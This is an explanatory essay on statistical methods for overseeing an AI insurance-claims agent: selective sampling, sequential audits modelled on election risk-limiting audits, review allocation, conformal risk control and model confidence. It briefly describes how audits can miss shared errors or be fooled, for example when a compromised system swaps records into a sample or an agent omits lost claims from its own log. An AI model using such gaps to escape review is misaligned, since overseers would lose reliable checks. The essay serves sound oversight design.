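Disagreement can also be a reason to review less. *A Regret-Variance Trade-Off in Online Learning* (van der Hoeven, Zhivotovskiy and Cesa-Bianchi, 2022) studies numerical predictions under losses such as the squared error, where a compromise between differing experts has a smaller loss than the experts do on average. Suppose two experts put the justified share of a repair bill at 40% and 80%, and the agent answers 60%. If the truth is 40%, the agent's squared error is 0.04 and the experts' average is 0.08. If the truth is 60%, the agent's is zero and the experts' average is 0.04. In both cases the agent's error is 0.04 lower, which is the variance of the experts' two predictions.

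With $K$ experts, the regret of their algorithm in the squared-error case is at most

$$32 \ln K - \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_t (\hat y_t - y_t^*)^2,$$

where $\hat y_t$ is the agent's prediction and $y_t^*$ is the best expert's. With 100 experts, the left-hand term is about 147, however many bills arrive. If the squared gaps add up to more than about 295, the bound is negative, which means that the agent has done better than the best expert. Van der Hoeven and colleagues use this surplus to skip labels. Their algorithm samples less when the variance is large, and still achieves the optimal regret bound in expectation.

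An insurer that decides only whether to pay has no such surplus, because there is no option between paying and refusing. An office that decides both whether to pay and how much would therefore need more reviews when the rulebooks differ on whether to pay, and fewer when they differ on the amount.

### Searching a pool of cases

Selective sampling must handle claims in the order they arrive. In *pool-based active learning*, the learner starts with a large set of unlabelled cases, chooses which to label, and tries to learn a good rule. The cases come from a fixed distribution, so this theory doesn't cover an opponent who changes them during the year.

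Choosing which outputs to label can greatly reduce the number of labels needed. Suppose every claim has a fraud score, and all claims above some unknown cutoff are fraudulent. An office that reviews claims at random needs on the order of 1,000 labels to find a cutoff that misjudges at most one claim in 1,000. It needs only about ten if it reviews the middle claim, discards the half that the answer settles, and repeats. *On the Sample Complexity of Active Learning with Membership Queries* (Wang and Dughmi, 2026) uses this example to introduce the difference between $1/\epsilon$ labels and $\log(1/\epsilon)$ labels, where $\epsilon$ is the acceptable error rate.

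Binary search works because each label rules out many cutoffs. Suppose instead that one of 1,000 garages is crooked, and each candidate rule blacklists a different garage. Reviewing a claim from one garage reveals almost nothing about the others, so the office may have to review claims from nearly all of them. The *star number* measures this problem. It is the largest number of cases that can be chosen so that, for each case, some rival rule disagrees with a fixed base rule on that case alone among them. It is two for cutoffs and about 1,000 for the garages. With noise-free labels from a pool, learners can reduce the number of labels they need to $\log(1/\epsilon)$ exactly when the star number is finite. Wang and Dughmi point out that it is infinite even for rules that apply a cutoff to a weighted sum of two scores.

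For that rule, a learner that can invent cases as well as choose them again needs only about $\log(1/\epsilon)$ labels. The office might write fictitious claims and ask reviewers to decide them. This could work for questions of policy wording but hardly for fraud, because a fictitious claim involves no real events for reviewers to check.

The savings from active learning are less dramatic when labels are noisy or no rule is perfect. In *A Competitive Algorithm for Agnostic Active Learning*, Price and Zhou (2023) wrote that active learning then needs exponentially fewer labels for some sets of rules but offers little or no improvement for others. ("Agnostic" means that the theory doesn't assume any rule is perfect.) In *Agnostic Active Learning Is Always Better Than Passive Learning*, Hanneke (2025) proved that active learning improves on random labelling for every set of rules. The leading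 term in the number of labels is smaller by a factor proportional to the best rule's error rate.

Here $R$ is that error rate, $L^*$ divided by the number of claims, and $\epsilon$ is now the extra error the office will accept beyond $R$. Random labelling takes about $1/\epsilon + R/\epsilon^2$ labels, up to logarithmic factors and a factor for the complexity of the rules. Multiplying the leading term, $R/\epsilon^2$, by $R$ gives $R^2/\epsilon^2$. *The Relationship Between Agnostic Selective Classification Active Learning and the Disagreement Coefficient* (2017) had already reached that rate in favourable cases, and cites a proof that some problems require it.

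If the best rule is wrong on 2% of claims and the office accepts another 0.5%, random labelling takes about 1,000 labels before those factors, and Hanneke's leading term is 16. But the smaller terms matter at this scale. For a set of rules like the garage blacklists, the office needs about $1/\epsilon$ labels, or 200 here, even without noise, so the saving is closer to fivefold. If the best rule is wrong on 30% of claims, the factor of $R$ reduces the leading term by only about two-thirds. As with first-order regret, the benefit is largest when the best rule is rarely wrong.

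Earlier general bounds included another factor, often the *disagreement coefficient*, which measures how much of the pool is disputed among rules close to the best one. In the garage example, suppose the best rule is to blacklist nobody. Each other rule differs from it on one claim in 1,000, but together these differences cover every claim, so the coefficient is about 1,000. *Beyond Disagreement-based Agnostic Active Learning* (2014) quotes bounds in which this coefficient multiplies the leading term, and a factor of 1,000 would more than cancel the fiftyfold gain from a 2% error rate. Hanneke removed the coefficient from the leading term.

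The method behind the result isolates the parts of the pool where labels vary most. *Optimal Learning Under Tsybakov Noise* (Hanneke, Wang and Xu, 2026) uses a similar approach for random labelling. Its algorithm looks for two good rules that have nearly the same error rate but disagree on many cases. Labels for those cases must be close to coin flips, since otherwise one rule would have a clearly lower error rate, so the algorithm handles them separately. An office that did this with the bathroom leaks could stop buying a label for each one and ask someone to rewrite the policy.

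### Prices that depend on the answer

Reviewing a transaction for fraud may pay for itself if it finds fraud, but otherwise it wastes money and perhaps an honest customer's goodwill. Sabato, Sarwate and Srebro (2018), in *Auditing*, study the extreme case in which the learner pays only for negative labels, which here means honest transactions.

If the office pays only for reviews of honest claims, that changes which claims it should review. Suppose 10,000 claims are ranked by fraud score, with the 500 fraudulent ones at the top. Binary search finds the cutoff in about 14 reviews, but many of those are of honest claims. Starting with the most suspicious claim and working down takes 501 reviews, but the office pays only for the last one, which is the first honest claim.

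The gap can be larger with more complicated rules. Suppose a claim is honest when its size, its reporting delay and the customer's number of earlier claims all fall within normal ranges. If every label counts towards the total, a learner may have to label the whole pool. An auditor who counts only reviews of honest claims, and works inward from both extremes of each measure, needs at most six. This advantage depends on where the fraud is. If fraudulent claims fall within the normal ranges and honest ones fall outside, the auditor's count may be as large as the pool.

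Noise limits these savings too. Sabato and colleagues show that, in general, the number of paid labels must be at least on the order of $R^2/\epsilon^2$ times a measure of the rules' complexity. Even for a simple cutoff, their algorithm needs a rough estimate of $R$ in advance to remove the dependence on how small $R$ is.

Medicare's recovery auditors are in roughly this position, since they earn nothing from a correct payment. The claims office is only partly in this position, because it pays for every review, even one that finds no error. Working down the ranked list pays for itself as long as more than one claim in twenty is wrong. If the scores separate fraudulent claims from honest ones, binary search is cheaper, because once the office knows the exact cutoff, it can refuse every claim above it without further review.

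### Apple tasting

The example so far assumes that the office can review any claim, whatever the agent decided. Often, though, the right answer comes to light only after one kind of decision. If investigators look only at claims the agent flags as fraudulent, the office finds out about false flags but never about fraud the agent missed. Learning theorists call this *apple tasting*, after the problem of sorting apples when the only way to tell whether one is good is to bite into it.

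A learner that only follows its record can keep repeating a mistake. Suppose 5% of hail-damage claims are fraudulent, and the agent stops flagging hail damage if its first 20 investigations all find honest customers. That happens 36% of the time. The agent then misses about 500 frauds among the year's 10,000 hail claims, at a cost of $2 million, and its record contains no errors that would reveal the problem.

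The usual remedy is to investigate some claims that the agent would otherwise pass. Suppose the office does this with probability $q$, and one of its 100 rulebooks is perfect. The extra investigations cost at most $200 \times 100{,}000 \times q$. The majority of the remaining rulebooks can make at most six different mistakes before only the perfect one is left. Each mistake takes about $1/q$ missed frauds to discover, so the misses cost at most about $4{,}000 \times 6/q$. The total is smallest when $q$ is about 3.5%. The office then spends up to $690,000 on about 3,500 investigations and loses up to the same amount on about 170 missed frauds. If it learned the truth about every claim for free, six mistakes would cost $24,000.

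Selective sampling avoids most of this problem because the office makes the decision to review a claim separately from the decision to pay it. An insurer returns to apple tasting if it investigates only suspicious claims and assumes the agent was right whenever the other customers don't complain.

### Errors that every rulebook shares

A selective sampler chooses claims by disagreement, so it rarely reviews an error that all the rulebooks make. If all 100 copied the misprinted flood exclusion, the version of the algorithm that assumes a perfect rulebook would never review a flood claim, and the general version would review 0.64% of them. Even when a reviewer finds the mistake, the agent doesn't change its behaviour, because at that review probability the update multiplies every rulebook's weight by $e^{-3}$, or about 0.05, which leaves each rulebook's share of the total the same. The agent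 could wrongly refuse 500 flood claims, a loss of $2 million, without adding to its regret, because the best rulebook makes the same mistake.

An error can escape review even when most rulebooks get the claim right. Once the best rulebook holds 99.9% of the weight, the office reviews only about 1% of the claims on which the other 99 all disagree with it. That makes sense if the best rulebook is better on every kind of claim, but it might be excellent on car repairs and poor on floods. Castro and colleagues mention earlier methods based on the largest unweighted disagreement among the experts. With these, the office would keep reviewing such claims, but it would need more reviews overall and would still miss the misprint that was copied into all 100 rulebooks. Using several AI models as the experts wouldn't necessarily help, since models trained on similar data may make the same mistakes.

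To fix a shared error, someone has to read the reviewers' findings and write a new rulebook. The office would review about three of 500 wrongly refused flood claims, and a person who noticed three reversals on the same clause could probably find the misprint. The office could then score the corrected rulebook on the labels it already has. But if a misprint affects only 100 claims a year, there is about a 53% chance that the office reviews none of them.

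## Audits that stop when the evidence is sufficient

Selective sampling helps the office decide which rulebook to trust. A manager or regulator often asks a simpler question, such as whether the agent gets fewer than 2% of claims wrong. The office can answer it by reviewing random claims until the evidence is strong enough. The number of reviews needed depends on how far the agent's true error rate is from the limit.

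### Why early looks mislead

An ordinary statistical test fixes the number of observations in advance. Suppose an inspector wants to know whether a coin is fair, and accepts a 5% risk of wrongly calling a fair coin biased. If he tosses it 1,000 times and runs the test once, at the end, the risk is 5%. If he runs the test after every 100 tosses and stops at the first significant result, the risk rises to about 19%, because a fair coin has ten chances to look biased. If he sets no limit on the number of tosses, he will eventually call any fair coin biased.

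*Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, gives two examples of people doing this: companies watch online experiments continuously, and researchers add participants when a result is "almost significant". An office that reviews claims all year would be similarly tempted to stop paying for reviews as soon as the numbers look good.

### Betting against a hypothesis

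In the 1940s the statistician Abraham Wald devised a test that allows a decision after every observation. It compares two hypotheses by multiplying together, for each observation $x_i$, the probability of that observation under each:

$$M_t = \prod_{i=1}^{t} \frac{p_1(x_i)}{p_0(x_i)}.$$

One can think of $M_t$ as the money of a gambler who starts with $1 and bets against $p_0$ at odds that are fair if $p_0$ is true. In that case, her expected wealth stays at $1 however long she plays. If she stops once she has $20, her chance of getting there is at most 5%, because a higher chance would put her expected wealth above $1. The tester can therefore look after every observation and reject $p_0$ as soon as $M_t$ reaches 20, with at most a 5% chance of rejecting it wrongly. For a risk of $\alpha$, the threshold is $1/\alpha$. This result is called Ville's inequality.

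An *e-value* is the gambler's wealth in any game of this kind, as long as it averages at most $1 when the hypothesis is true. *Hypothesis Testing with E-values* (2024) is a book about e-values. Wald's original test also has a lower boundary, where the tester stops and accepts $p_0$. *Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs* (2026) points out that without this boundary, Wald's test is the same as the e-value test based on likelihood ratios.

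### Checking an election by hand

Elections offer a clear working example. Machines count most American paper ballots, and a *risk-limiting audit* checks enough of the paper by hand to give strong evidence that the reported winner really won. *Auditing Indian Elections* (2019) defines the *risk limit* $\alpha$ as the largest chance that the audit stops before a full hand count when that count would show a different outcome.

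In a *ballot-polling* audit, officials look at random ballots without comparing each one to the machine's reading of it. With two candidates, a widely used method called BRAVO works like this:

1. Choose a risk limit, such as 5%, and list where every ballot is stored.
2. Start a score at 1. Let $s$ be the reported winner's share of the vote.
3. Draw a ballot at random. If it is for the reported winner, multiply the score by $2s$. If it is for the loser, multiply by $2(1-s)$.
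4. Confirm the result when the score reaches $1/\alpha$.
5. If the score still hasn't reached $1/\alpha$ after some maximum number of ballots, count all the ballots by hand.

In a race with a reported result of 60 to 40, each vote for the winner multiplies the score by 1.2 and each vote for the loser multiplies it by 0.8. If the race was a tie, the two factors average 1, so the score behaves like a gambler's wealth in a fair game and has at most a 5% chance of reaching 20. If the reported winner lost, the chance is even lower. If the score never reaches 20, the audit goes on to a full count, which corrects the wrong result.

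An audit has to be able to trigger a hand count that can change the result. Under Virginia's first law on these audits, in force from 2018, they started after the deadline for a recount and had no effect on the result. Lindeman (2018), in *City of Fairfax, VA Pilot Risk-Limiting Audit*, objected that this defeats their central purpose. (Virginia now audits before it certifies the result.) An insurer that audits its agent but cannot suspend it has much the same problem.

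The number of ballots depends on how fast the score grows. If the reported result is right and the winner's margin is $m$, then $s = (1+m)/2$, and the logarithm of the score rises on average by

$$s\ln(2s) + (1-s)\ln(2(1-s)) \approx \frac{m^2}{2}$$

per ballot. It has to reach $\ln(1/\alpha)$, which takes about

$$\frac{2\ln(1/\alpha)}{m^2}$$

ballots. At a 5% risk limit, that is about 150 ballots for a margin of 20% and 15,000 for a margin of 2%. The size of the electorate hardly matters unless the sample is a large part of it.

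Real audits usually draw more than this average, because officials collect ballots in rounds and want to finish in one. *Bernoulli Ballot Polling* (Ottoboni, Bernhard and colleagues, 2018) puts the sample needed for a 90% chance of finishing in one round at two to four times the average. Virginia's audit of its 2024 US Senate race fits this. The margin was 8.98% and the risk limit was 10%, so the formula gives an average of about 570 ballots. According to the Virginia Department of Elections' *November 2024 Risk-Limiting Audit Report* (2025), officials examined 1,878 of the 4,523,576 ballots cast, or 0.04%, and met the risk limit in the first round.

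A second Virginia audit that week, of a race for the House of Representatives, took far more work even though the margin was wider, at 12.78%. Officials counted whole batches of ballots and compared the totals with the machines', so their random sample was only 19 batches, even though these held 137,627 ballots. The claims office would be similarly inefficient if it reviewed every claim from 19 random days instead of the same number of claims scattered over the year.

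Officials need fewer ballots if they can compare each one with the machine's record of it. For the 2018 pilot in the city of Fairfax, where the margin was about 11 points, Lindeman expected about 71 such comparisons to meet a 5% risk limit. A ballot-polling sample of 300 had only about an even chance of meeting a 10% limit. The claims office can always make this comparison, because it has the agent's decision on every claim.

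Sampling saves no work in a very close race. In Georgia's 2020 presidential contest, the margin in the machine count was 0.3%, for which the formula gives a sample of about 670,000 ballots at a 5% risk limit. Retrieving that many individual ballots would have been slower than counting all of them, so officials in all 159 counties hand-counted just over five million ballots, as VotingWorks' *Risk-Limiting Audit Report* (2020) describes. The full count upheld the original outcome.

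In November 2026 Texas began its first mandatory statewide audit of this kind, covering a Senate race with a 12-point margin. *Texas launches audit of Senate race results after Democratic sweep* (Radcliffe, 2026) reports that some critics demanded a full count because the audit examines only a fraction of the votes. With a 5% risk limit, the formula gives a sample of about 420 ballots out of roughly ten million. The strength of the evidence depends on the number of ballots sampled and the margin, and hardly at all on the fraction of votes sampled. One critic also wanted an investigation into whether the voters were eligible, but a full count would help no more than a sample with that, since both show only how the ballots were marked.

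### Certifying the claims agent

Suppose the office wants at most a 5% chance of certifying an agent whose true error rate is 2% or more. It expects the agent's rate to be about 0.5%, so it bets on 0.5% against 2%. Each correct decision multiplies the score by $0.995/0.98$, or about 1.015, and each error multiplies it by $0.005/0.02$, or 0.25. The office certifies the agent when the score reaches 20. With no errors this takes 198 reviews, and offsetting each error takes about 91 more correct decisions.

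When the true rate is $p$, the limit is $q$ and the office bets on $p$, the logarithm of the score grows on average by

$$D(p\,\|\,q) = p\ln\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

per review. This quantity is the *relative entropy* between the two error rates, and measures how quickly data from one of them rule out the other. For $p = 0.5\%$ and $q = 2\%$ it is

$$0.005 \times \ln 0.25 + 0.995 \times \ln 1.0153 = -0.00693 + 0.01511 = 0.00818.$$

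Since $\ln 20$ is about 3.00, the office needs $3.00/0.00818$, or roughly 370 reviews, on average. No test that gives the same guarantee and eventually certifies every such agent can use fewer reviews on average.

| True error rate | Growth per review | Average reviews to certify | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.0202 | 150 | $30,000 |
| 0.5% | 0.00818 | 370 | $73,000 |
| 1.0% | 0.00312 | 960 | $192,000 |
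| 1.5% | 0.000698 | 4,300 | $860,000 |
| 1.9% | 0.0000259 | 115,500 | $23.1 million |

Near the limit, $D(p\,\|\,q)$ is approximately $(q-p)^2/(2q(1-q))$, so halving the margin quadruples the work, as in an election audit. Setting $q$ to one half gives the $m^2/2$ of the ballot formula. The last row assumes an endless supply of claims. In a year with only 100,000, the office would probably end up reviewing most of them, the equivalent of a full hand count in an election.

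The table also assumes that the office bets on the true rate, which it doesn't know. If it bets on 0.5% and the truth is 1%, certification takes about 2,500 reviews instead of 960. If the truth is 1.5%, the score shrinks on average and the agent will probably never pass, even though its rate is under the limit. The office can protect itself by splitting its stake equally among bets on 0.5%, 1% and 1.5% and adding the results. The total reaches 20 by the time any one bet has grown 60-fold. Since $\ln 60$ is 37% larger than $\ln 20$, this takes at most about 37% more reviews than the best of the three bets would need alone.

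*Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* says that freedom to stop at any time also reduces an audit's power, its chance of reaching the right conclusion from a given amount of data. A fixed test of about 460 reviews can pass the agent with up to four errors. The sequential audit, with its bets set for an error rate of 0.5%, can certify the agent within that many reviews only if it finds no more than two. However, the fixed test always takes 460 reviews, and it fails about one in twelve agents whose true error rate is 0.5%. The sequential audit eventually passes all of them and takes about 90 fewer reviews on average, although an unlucky run can be much longer.

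So far the audit has no way to fail a bad agent, so the office would go on reviewing an agent with a 3% error rate indefinitely. Wald's lower boundary fixes this by having the office also stop, and reject the agent, when the score falls to 1/20. The office then rejects the 3% agent after 110 to 165 reviews on average, and it rejects a 0.5% agent at most 5% of the time. An agent at 1.5% would usually fail too, so the office should use this boundary only if it is willing to lose agents that are under the limit but close to it.

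### What the certificate depends on

The guarantee requires a random draw from a complete list. Texas officials started theirs by rolling twenty ten-sided dice in public. Lindeman adds that the list of ballots must not rely on the accuracy of the voting system. Likewise, the office should take its list of claims from the mailroom, because an agent that lost 2,000 claims would also leave them out of its own log. The office also has to lock the agent's recorded decisions before it draws the sample. In Fairfax, officials received the machine's ballot-by-ballot records only after the draw, and Lindeman notes that a compromised system could in principle have swapped correct records into the sample. The office can't use labels from selective sampling unless it corrects for having reviewed disputed claims more often.

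Ballots stay the same after election day, but an AI agent keeps deciding new claims. If the office samples from January's finished claims, the certificate is valid for January even if the agent was erratic that month. To rely on it in June, the office has to assume that neither the agent nor the mix of claims has changed. For an agent with a 0.5% error rate, a new certificate every month would take about 4,400 reviews a year and cost $880,000. Each certificate carries a 5% risk of being wrong, so an agent whose error rate stayed at 2% all year could have up to a 46% chance of receiving at least one wrong certificate. An office that cut back its reviews after several clean months would depend even more on the agent and the mix of claims staying the same.

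The reviewers also have to be right. Hand counts come close to this because a person can usually see what a voter meant. In the Virginia batches, people and machines disagreed on 80 of 137,627 ballots, for example where a resting pen had left a stray mark. Claims are harder to judge. If reviewers wrongly reverse 1% of correct decisions, an agent with a true error rate of 0.5% appears to have a rate of about 1.5%, and certifying it takes about 4,200 reviews instead of 370. This wastes money but keeps the guarantee intact. However, if reviewers miss half of all errors, an agent with a true rate of 3% also appears to have a rate of 1.5%, so it can pass, and more reviews make that wrong result more likely.

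### Dividing reviews among claim types

A certificate can be correct even when the agent has a serious fault. An agent that wrongly refuses 500 flood claims, and makes no other mistakes, has an error rate of 0.5%. It passes after about 370 reviews, which on average include only about two of the wrongly refused claims. The office may therefore want a separate error rate for each of its ten types of claim, and would then have to decide how to divide the reviews among them.

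The statistician Jerzy Neyman gave the standard rule in 1934. If the labels for type $q$ have variance $A_q$, the average of $n_q$ labels has a squared error of about $A_q/n_q$. One more label reduces this by about $A_q/n_q^2$, and the best division makes that reduction the same for every type. So $n_q$ should be proportional to $\sqrt{A_q}$. If accuracy on some types matters more, or their reviews cost more, the rule becomes

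$$n_q \propto \sqrt{\frac{w_q A_q}{c_q}},$$

where $w_q$ is the importance of type $q$ and $c_q$ is the price of a label.

In the easy year, the agent gets 15% of back-injury claims wrong and about 0.56% of each other type. The variance of a yes-or-no label is $p(1-p)$, so the variance for back injuries is about 23 times that of any other type, and the standard deviation is 4.8 times as large. With 1,000 reviews, Neyman's rule assigns about 348 to back injuries and 72 to each of the other nine types. Following this rule, an office would need about 590 reviews, 41% fewer, to match the total squared error of 1,000 reviews divided equally among the types.

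The office can also use AI predictions to learn more from each label reviewers provide. In *prediction-powered inference*, a model predicts the label of every claim, and reviewers measure its error on a random sample. Suppose a second model marks 3.0% of all claims as wrongly decided. In a random sample of 1,000, it marks 3.2% while reviewers find 2.4%. The model's figure for the sample is 0.8 percentage points too high, so the office subtracts 0.8 from 3.0 and estimates an error rate of 2.2%. Even badly biased predictions don't bias the estimate, as long as the sample comes from the same population as the rest of the claims.

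A refinement called PPI++ multiplies the predictions by a number $\lambda$ between 0 and 1:

$$\hat\theta = \lambda\,\bar f_{\text{all}} + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(Y_i - \lambda f_i\right),$$

where $Y_i$ is the label of a reviewed claim, $f_i$ is the prediction for it and $\bar f_{\text{all}}$ is the average prediction over all claims. If the predictions are useless, $\lambda$ is zero and the formula gives the plain average of the labels. The difficulty $A_q$ is now the variance of $Y - \lambda f$ at the best $\lambda$, or how much the labels vary after the office has made the best use of the predictions.

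Nobody knows these difficulties in advance. *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (Ye, Lyu and Tao, 2026) presents a method for estimating them while spending the budget. The method starts with three labels for each task, then assigns each further label to the task with the largest expected reduction in error per dollar. Tasks with few labels get a bonus, because a hard task can look easy if its first few labels happen to agree.

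Ye and colleagues first tested the method on 100 simulated survey questions. With a budget of 2,000 labels, dividing the labels evenly gave an expected squared error 36.4% higher than that of an "oracle" that knew every question's difficulty, compared with 3.4% higher for their method. The method needed up to 22.7% fewer labels to match the actual error of an even division that used the same predictions.

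They then used 68 multiple-choice questions from a real survey, each answered by 651 to 2,058 people. GPT-4.1-mini had predicted each person's answers from that person's profile. Question difficulty ranged from 0.024 to 0.239, a tenfold spread, yet the method saved at most 4.5% of labels.

The possible savings were small largely because Neyman's rule assigns labels in proportion to the square root of difficulty, so a tenfold spread in difficulty becomes about a threefold spread in labels. If half the questions had been at each extreme, dividing the labels evenly would have produced only 27% more error than the best division. Most questions were between those extremes, and the actual figure was about 10%. Knowing every question's difficulty perfectly would therefore have saved only about 9% of the labels.

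The method also had to learn each question's difficulty from the same labels it used for its estimates. This caused trouble on the 25 questions with only two possible answers. If the first few people happened to agree, the question looked easy and got fewer further labels while its estimate was still wrong. Below about 1,650 labels in total, or 24 per question, dividing the labels evenly gave a lower error.

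The AI predictions also helped little. On 21 of the questions, the model gave everyone the same answer, which can't explain why people differ. With 2,000 labels divided evenly, adding the predictions reduced the squared error by only about 2%. People weren't very consistent either. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, their answers agreed with their own earlier ones at 0.817 and with the model's predictions at 0.757, so some of the difficulty was noise that no model could have predicted.

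Adaptive division helps more when tasks differ in more than difficulty. Ye and colleagues also constructed cases in which the importance of the questions, the price of a label and the difficulty varied together, and there the method's error was up to 40% lower than with an even division. This might well apply to a claims office, since a back-injury claim can be worth far more than a windscreen claim and take longer to review.

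But misleading first labels would be an even worse problem for the office, because errors are rare. With three initial reviews per type, the office has a 61% chance of finding no errors among the back injuries, and its hardest type would then look as easy as the rest. Thirty initial reviews per type would cut that chance to under 1%, at a cost of $60,000.

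## Letting confident outputs through without review

A random audit shows how often the agent is wrong, but it finds only a few of the claims the agent got wrong. If the agent attaches a confidence score to each decision, the office can let the confident decisions stand and review the rest. Machine learning researchers call this *selective prediction*. They measure its performance by *coverage*, the share of decisions the office lets stand without review, and *selective risk*, the error rate among those decisions.

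Suppose that in the easy year the agent has low confidence on back-injury claims and high confidence on all others. The office reviews the 10,000 back-injury claims and accepts the other 90,000, so coverage is 90%. The accepted claims contain 500 errors, which is a selective risk of 0.56%. The reviews cost $2 million and the missed errors cost another $2 million. The adaptive rule cost $4.5 million in the same year because the office had to buy labels to find out which type was hard.

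### Chow's rule

C. K. Chow proposed a cost-based model of this choice in 1970, as *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* recounts. The break-even calculation for a single claim carries over, because the total cost is a sum over claims and the office minimizes it by taking the cheaper option each time. If an error costs $E$ and a review costs $R$, the office should review a claim when its chance of error $p$ satisfies

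$$p > \frac{R}{E}.$$

With $R$ at $200 and $E$ at $4,000, the break-even point is again 5%, so the office should accept decisions with at least a 95% chance of being right. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the rule doesn't require exact probabilities. If the threshold is 80%, a decision is accepted whether its chance of being right is 88% or 96%.

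*Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states the rule with a threshold that can vary from case to case. If an error on a windscreen claim costs $400, a review is worthwhile only when the agent is less than 50% sure. For an injury claim where an error costs $40,000, the threshold rises to 99.5%.

Lowering the threshold for review has diminishing returns. *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) describes Chow's result that the threshold is also the slope of the trade-off between errors and reviews. If the office reviews every claim with more than a 5% chance of error, the claims closest to that threshold yield one error per 20 reviews, at $4,000 per error caught. If it lowers the threshold to 1%, the claims closest to the new threshold yield one error per 100 reviews, at $20,000 per error caught.

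All this assumes the probabilities are right. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites work showing that Chow's rule does badly when the probability estimates are far off. Suppose the agent reports 97% confidence on claims it gets right only 85% of the time. The office would then accept an expected loss of $600 on each claim to avoid a $200 review.

### Setting the threshold from past reviews

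The office can avoid relying on the agent's probabilities by choosing the threshold from claims it has already reviewed. *Trusted Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the simplest version, which tries every threshold on a set of labelled cases and keeps the one that lets the most cases through while the error rate stays under the target.

The chosen threshold may have passed by luck. Suppose the target is 1% and the true error rate above some threshold is 1.5%. In a sample of 400 accepted claims, the office still has a 28% chance of finding four errors or fewer, which would meet the target. Trying many thresholds makes it more likely that at least one will pass by luck.

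Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, deals with this by starting at the strictest threshold and working down. At each step the method computes an upper limit on the error rate that allows for sampling error, and it stops the first time that limit exceeds the target. The chance of choosing a threshold that misses the target is then at most a set level, such as 10%. The number of labels needed depends heavily on how the office computes the limit. To certify a 1% target, a standard formula that ignores the variance of the labels needs about 15,000 accepted claims, even if every one is right, while a betting test like the one for sequential audits needs about 460.

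Some targets are out of reach however good the score is. In the hard year the agent gets 10,000 of the 100,000 claims wrong. To bring the error rate among accepted claims down to 2%, the office has to remove at least 8,163 claims, and that is if the score points only to wrong ones. In general, if the overall error rate is $\mu$ and the target is $\alpha$, the office must review at least a share

$$\frac{\mu - \alpha}{1 - \alpha}$$

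of all claims. Kotte recommends estimating $\mu$ first, because no choice of threshold or statistical method can get around this minimum.

### An average guarantee

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, give a simpler method with a weaker guarantee. Suppose the office has $n$ labelled claims, and $k(t)$ of them are both above the threshold $t$ and wrong. It picks the lowest threshold for which

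$$\frac{k(t) + 1}{n + 1} \le \alpha.$$

With 1,000 labelled claims and a target of 1%, at most nine may be accepted and wrong. The added 1 counts the next claim as an accepted error in advance, which brings the maximum to ten. If the next claim comes from the same source as the labelled ones, it is equally likely to be any of the 1,001, so the chance that the office accepts it and gets it wrong is at most 10 in 1,001, just under 1%.

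This limits accepted errors as a share of all claims. *Compositional Conformal Risk Control for Multi-Stage LLM Cascades* (2026) tracks the same quantity when several models handle a query in turn. The error rate among accepted claims can be higher. If the office accepts only a fifth of its claims, errors that make up 1% of all claims make up 5% of the accepted ones.

The method can't simply target the error rate among accepted claims, because its proof requires a loss that never rises as the threshold gets stricter, and that rate can rise. If 1,000 accepted claims include ten errors, and a stricter threshold drops 200 claims, only one of them wrong, the rate rises from 1% to 1.1%. The method can instead target the share of all claims that are accepted and wrong, which never rises. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that when a loss can rise this way, the result can miss the target by almost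 any amount. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) extends the guarantee to cases where, roughly speaking, one extra labelled claim barely changes the result. Kotte's step-by-step search doesn't require a loss that never rises.

The guarantee is also an average over both the labelled sample and the new case, as the textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains. With 1,000 labelled claims, an office that follows the formula has about a 46% chance of choosing a threshold whose true rate is above 1%, and about a 7% chance of choosing one whose true rate is above 1.5%. Like a certificate for the agent as a whole, the guarantee doesn't apply to each type of claim separately.

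It fails altogether when the cases change. Suppose the office sets its threshold in May and a storm in October brings kinds of damage the agent has rarely seen. Angelopoulos and colleagues give a limit on how much worse the result can get, but the limit includes a penalty for every labelled claim. If the distribution of claims shifts by only 0.1% between May and October, 1,000 labelled claims add 100 percentage points to the limit, which makes it useless.

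Reweighting can help when only the mix of cases changes. If hail damage goes from 10% to 30% of claims, the office can triple the weight of each hail claim in its labelled set. This works as long as the agent is as accurate on hail claims as before. In Kotte's experiments with six open-weight models, thresholds set on one dataset missed the target in 14 of 16 moves to a dataset where errors were more common than the target allowed. A monitor given the label of every case correctly certified none of the 16, but getting those labels requires reviewing every case.

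### How well current models know when they are wrong

A model's stated confidence can be far from its actual success rate and still help distinguish the problems it will solve from those it won't. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra predict its chance of solving each of 87 open geometry conjectures that the model had picked itself. Its average prediction was 62%, but it solved nine (10%). Still, a randomly chosen success had a higher prediction than a randomly chosen failure 71% of the time. This measure, called AUROC, is 50% for a useless score and 100% for a perfect one. The model solved 24% of the problems it rated at 75% or higher, and 7% of the others.

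An office can correct inaccurate confidence scores by checking how often the agent is right at each level of stated confidence, but this doesn't help if the agent gives every claim the same score. The table shows what happens in two studies if a user accepts every answer with at least 90% confidence.

| Model and task | Answers accepted | Error rate among them |
|---|---|---|
| JEV, medical exam questions | 69% | 1.7% |
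| GPT-6 Luna Decisions, same questions | 77% | 2.7% |
| Kev 4B, same questions | 16% | 3.0% |
| Solar Decide Flash, same questions | 59% | 12.8% |
| Claude Fable 5, finance and insurance documents | 79% | 5.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, same documents | 100% | 17.1% |

In *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions*, Freyer, Glauert and colleagues (2026) tested 13 "decision models", which choose among fixed options and return a probability for each, on 1,273 questions. AUROC ranged from 77% to 90%. In the best case, a reviewer who checked the 31% of JEV's answers that fell below the threshold would have caught 134 of its 149 errors. However, the same threshold left an error rate seven times as high with Solar Decide Flash, so an office that changes models has to set its threshold again. JEV gave exactly the same probability in all three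 runs on only 45% of questions, so a claim near the threshold might go to a reviewer one day and pass without review the next.

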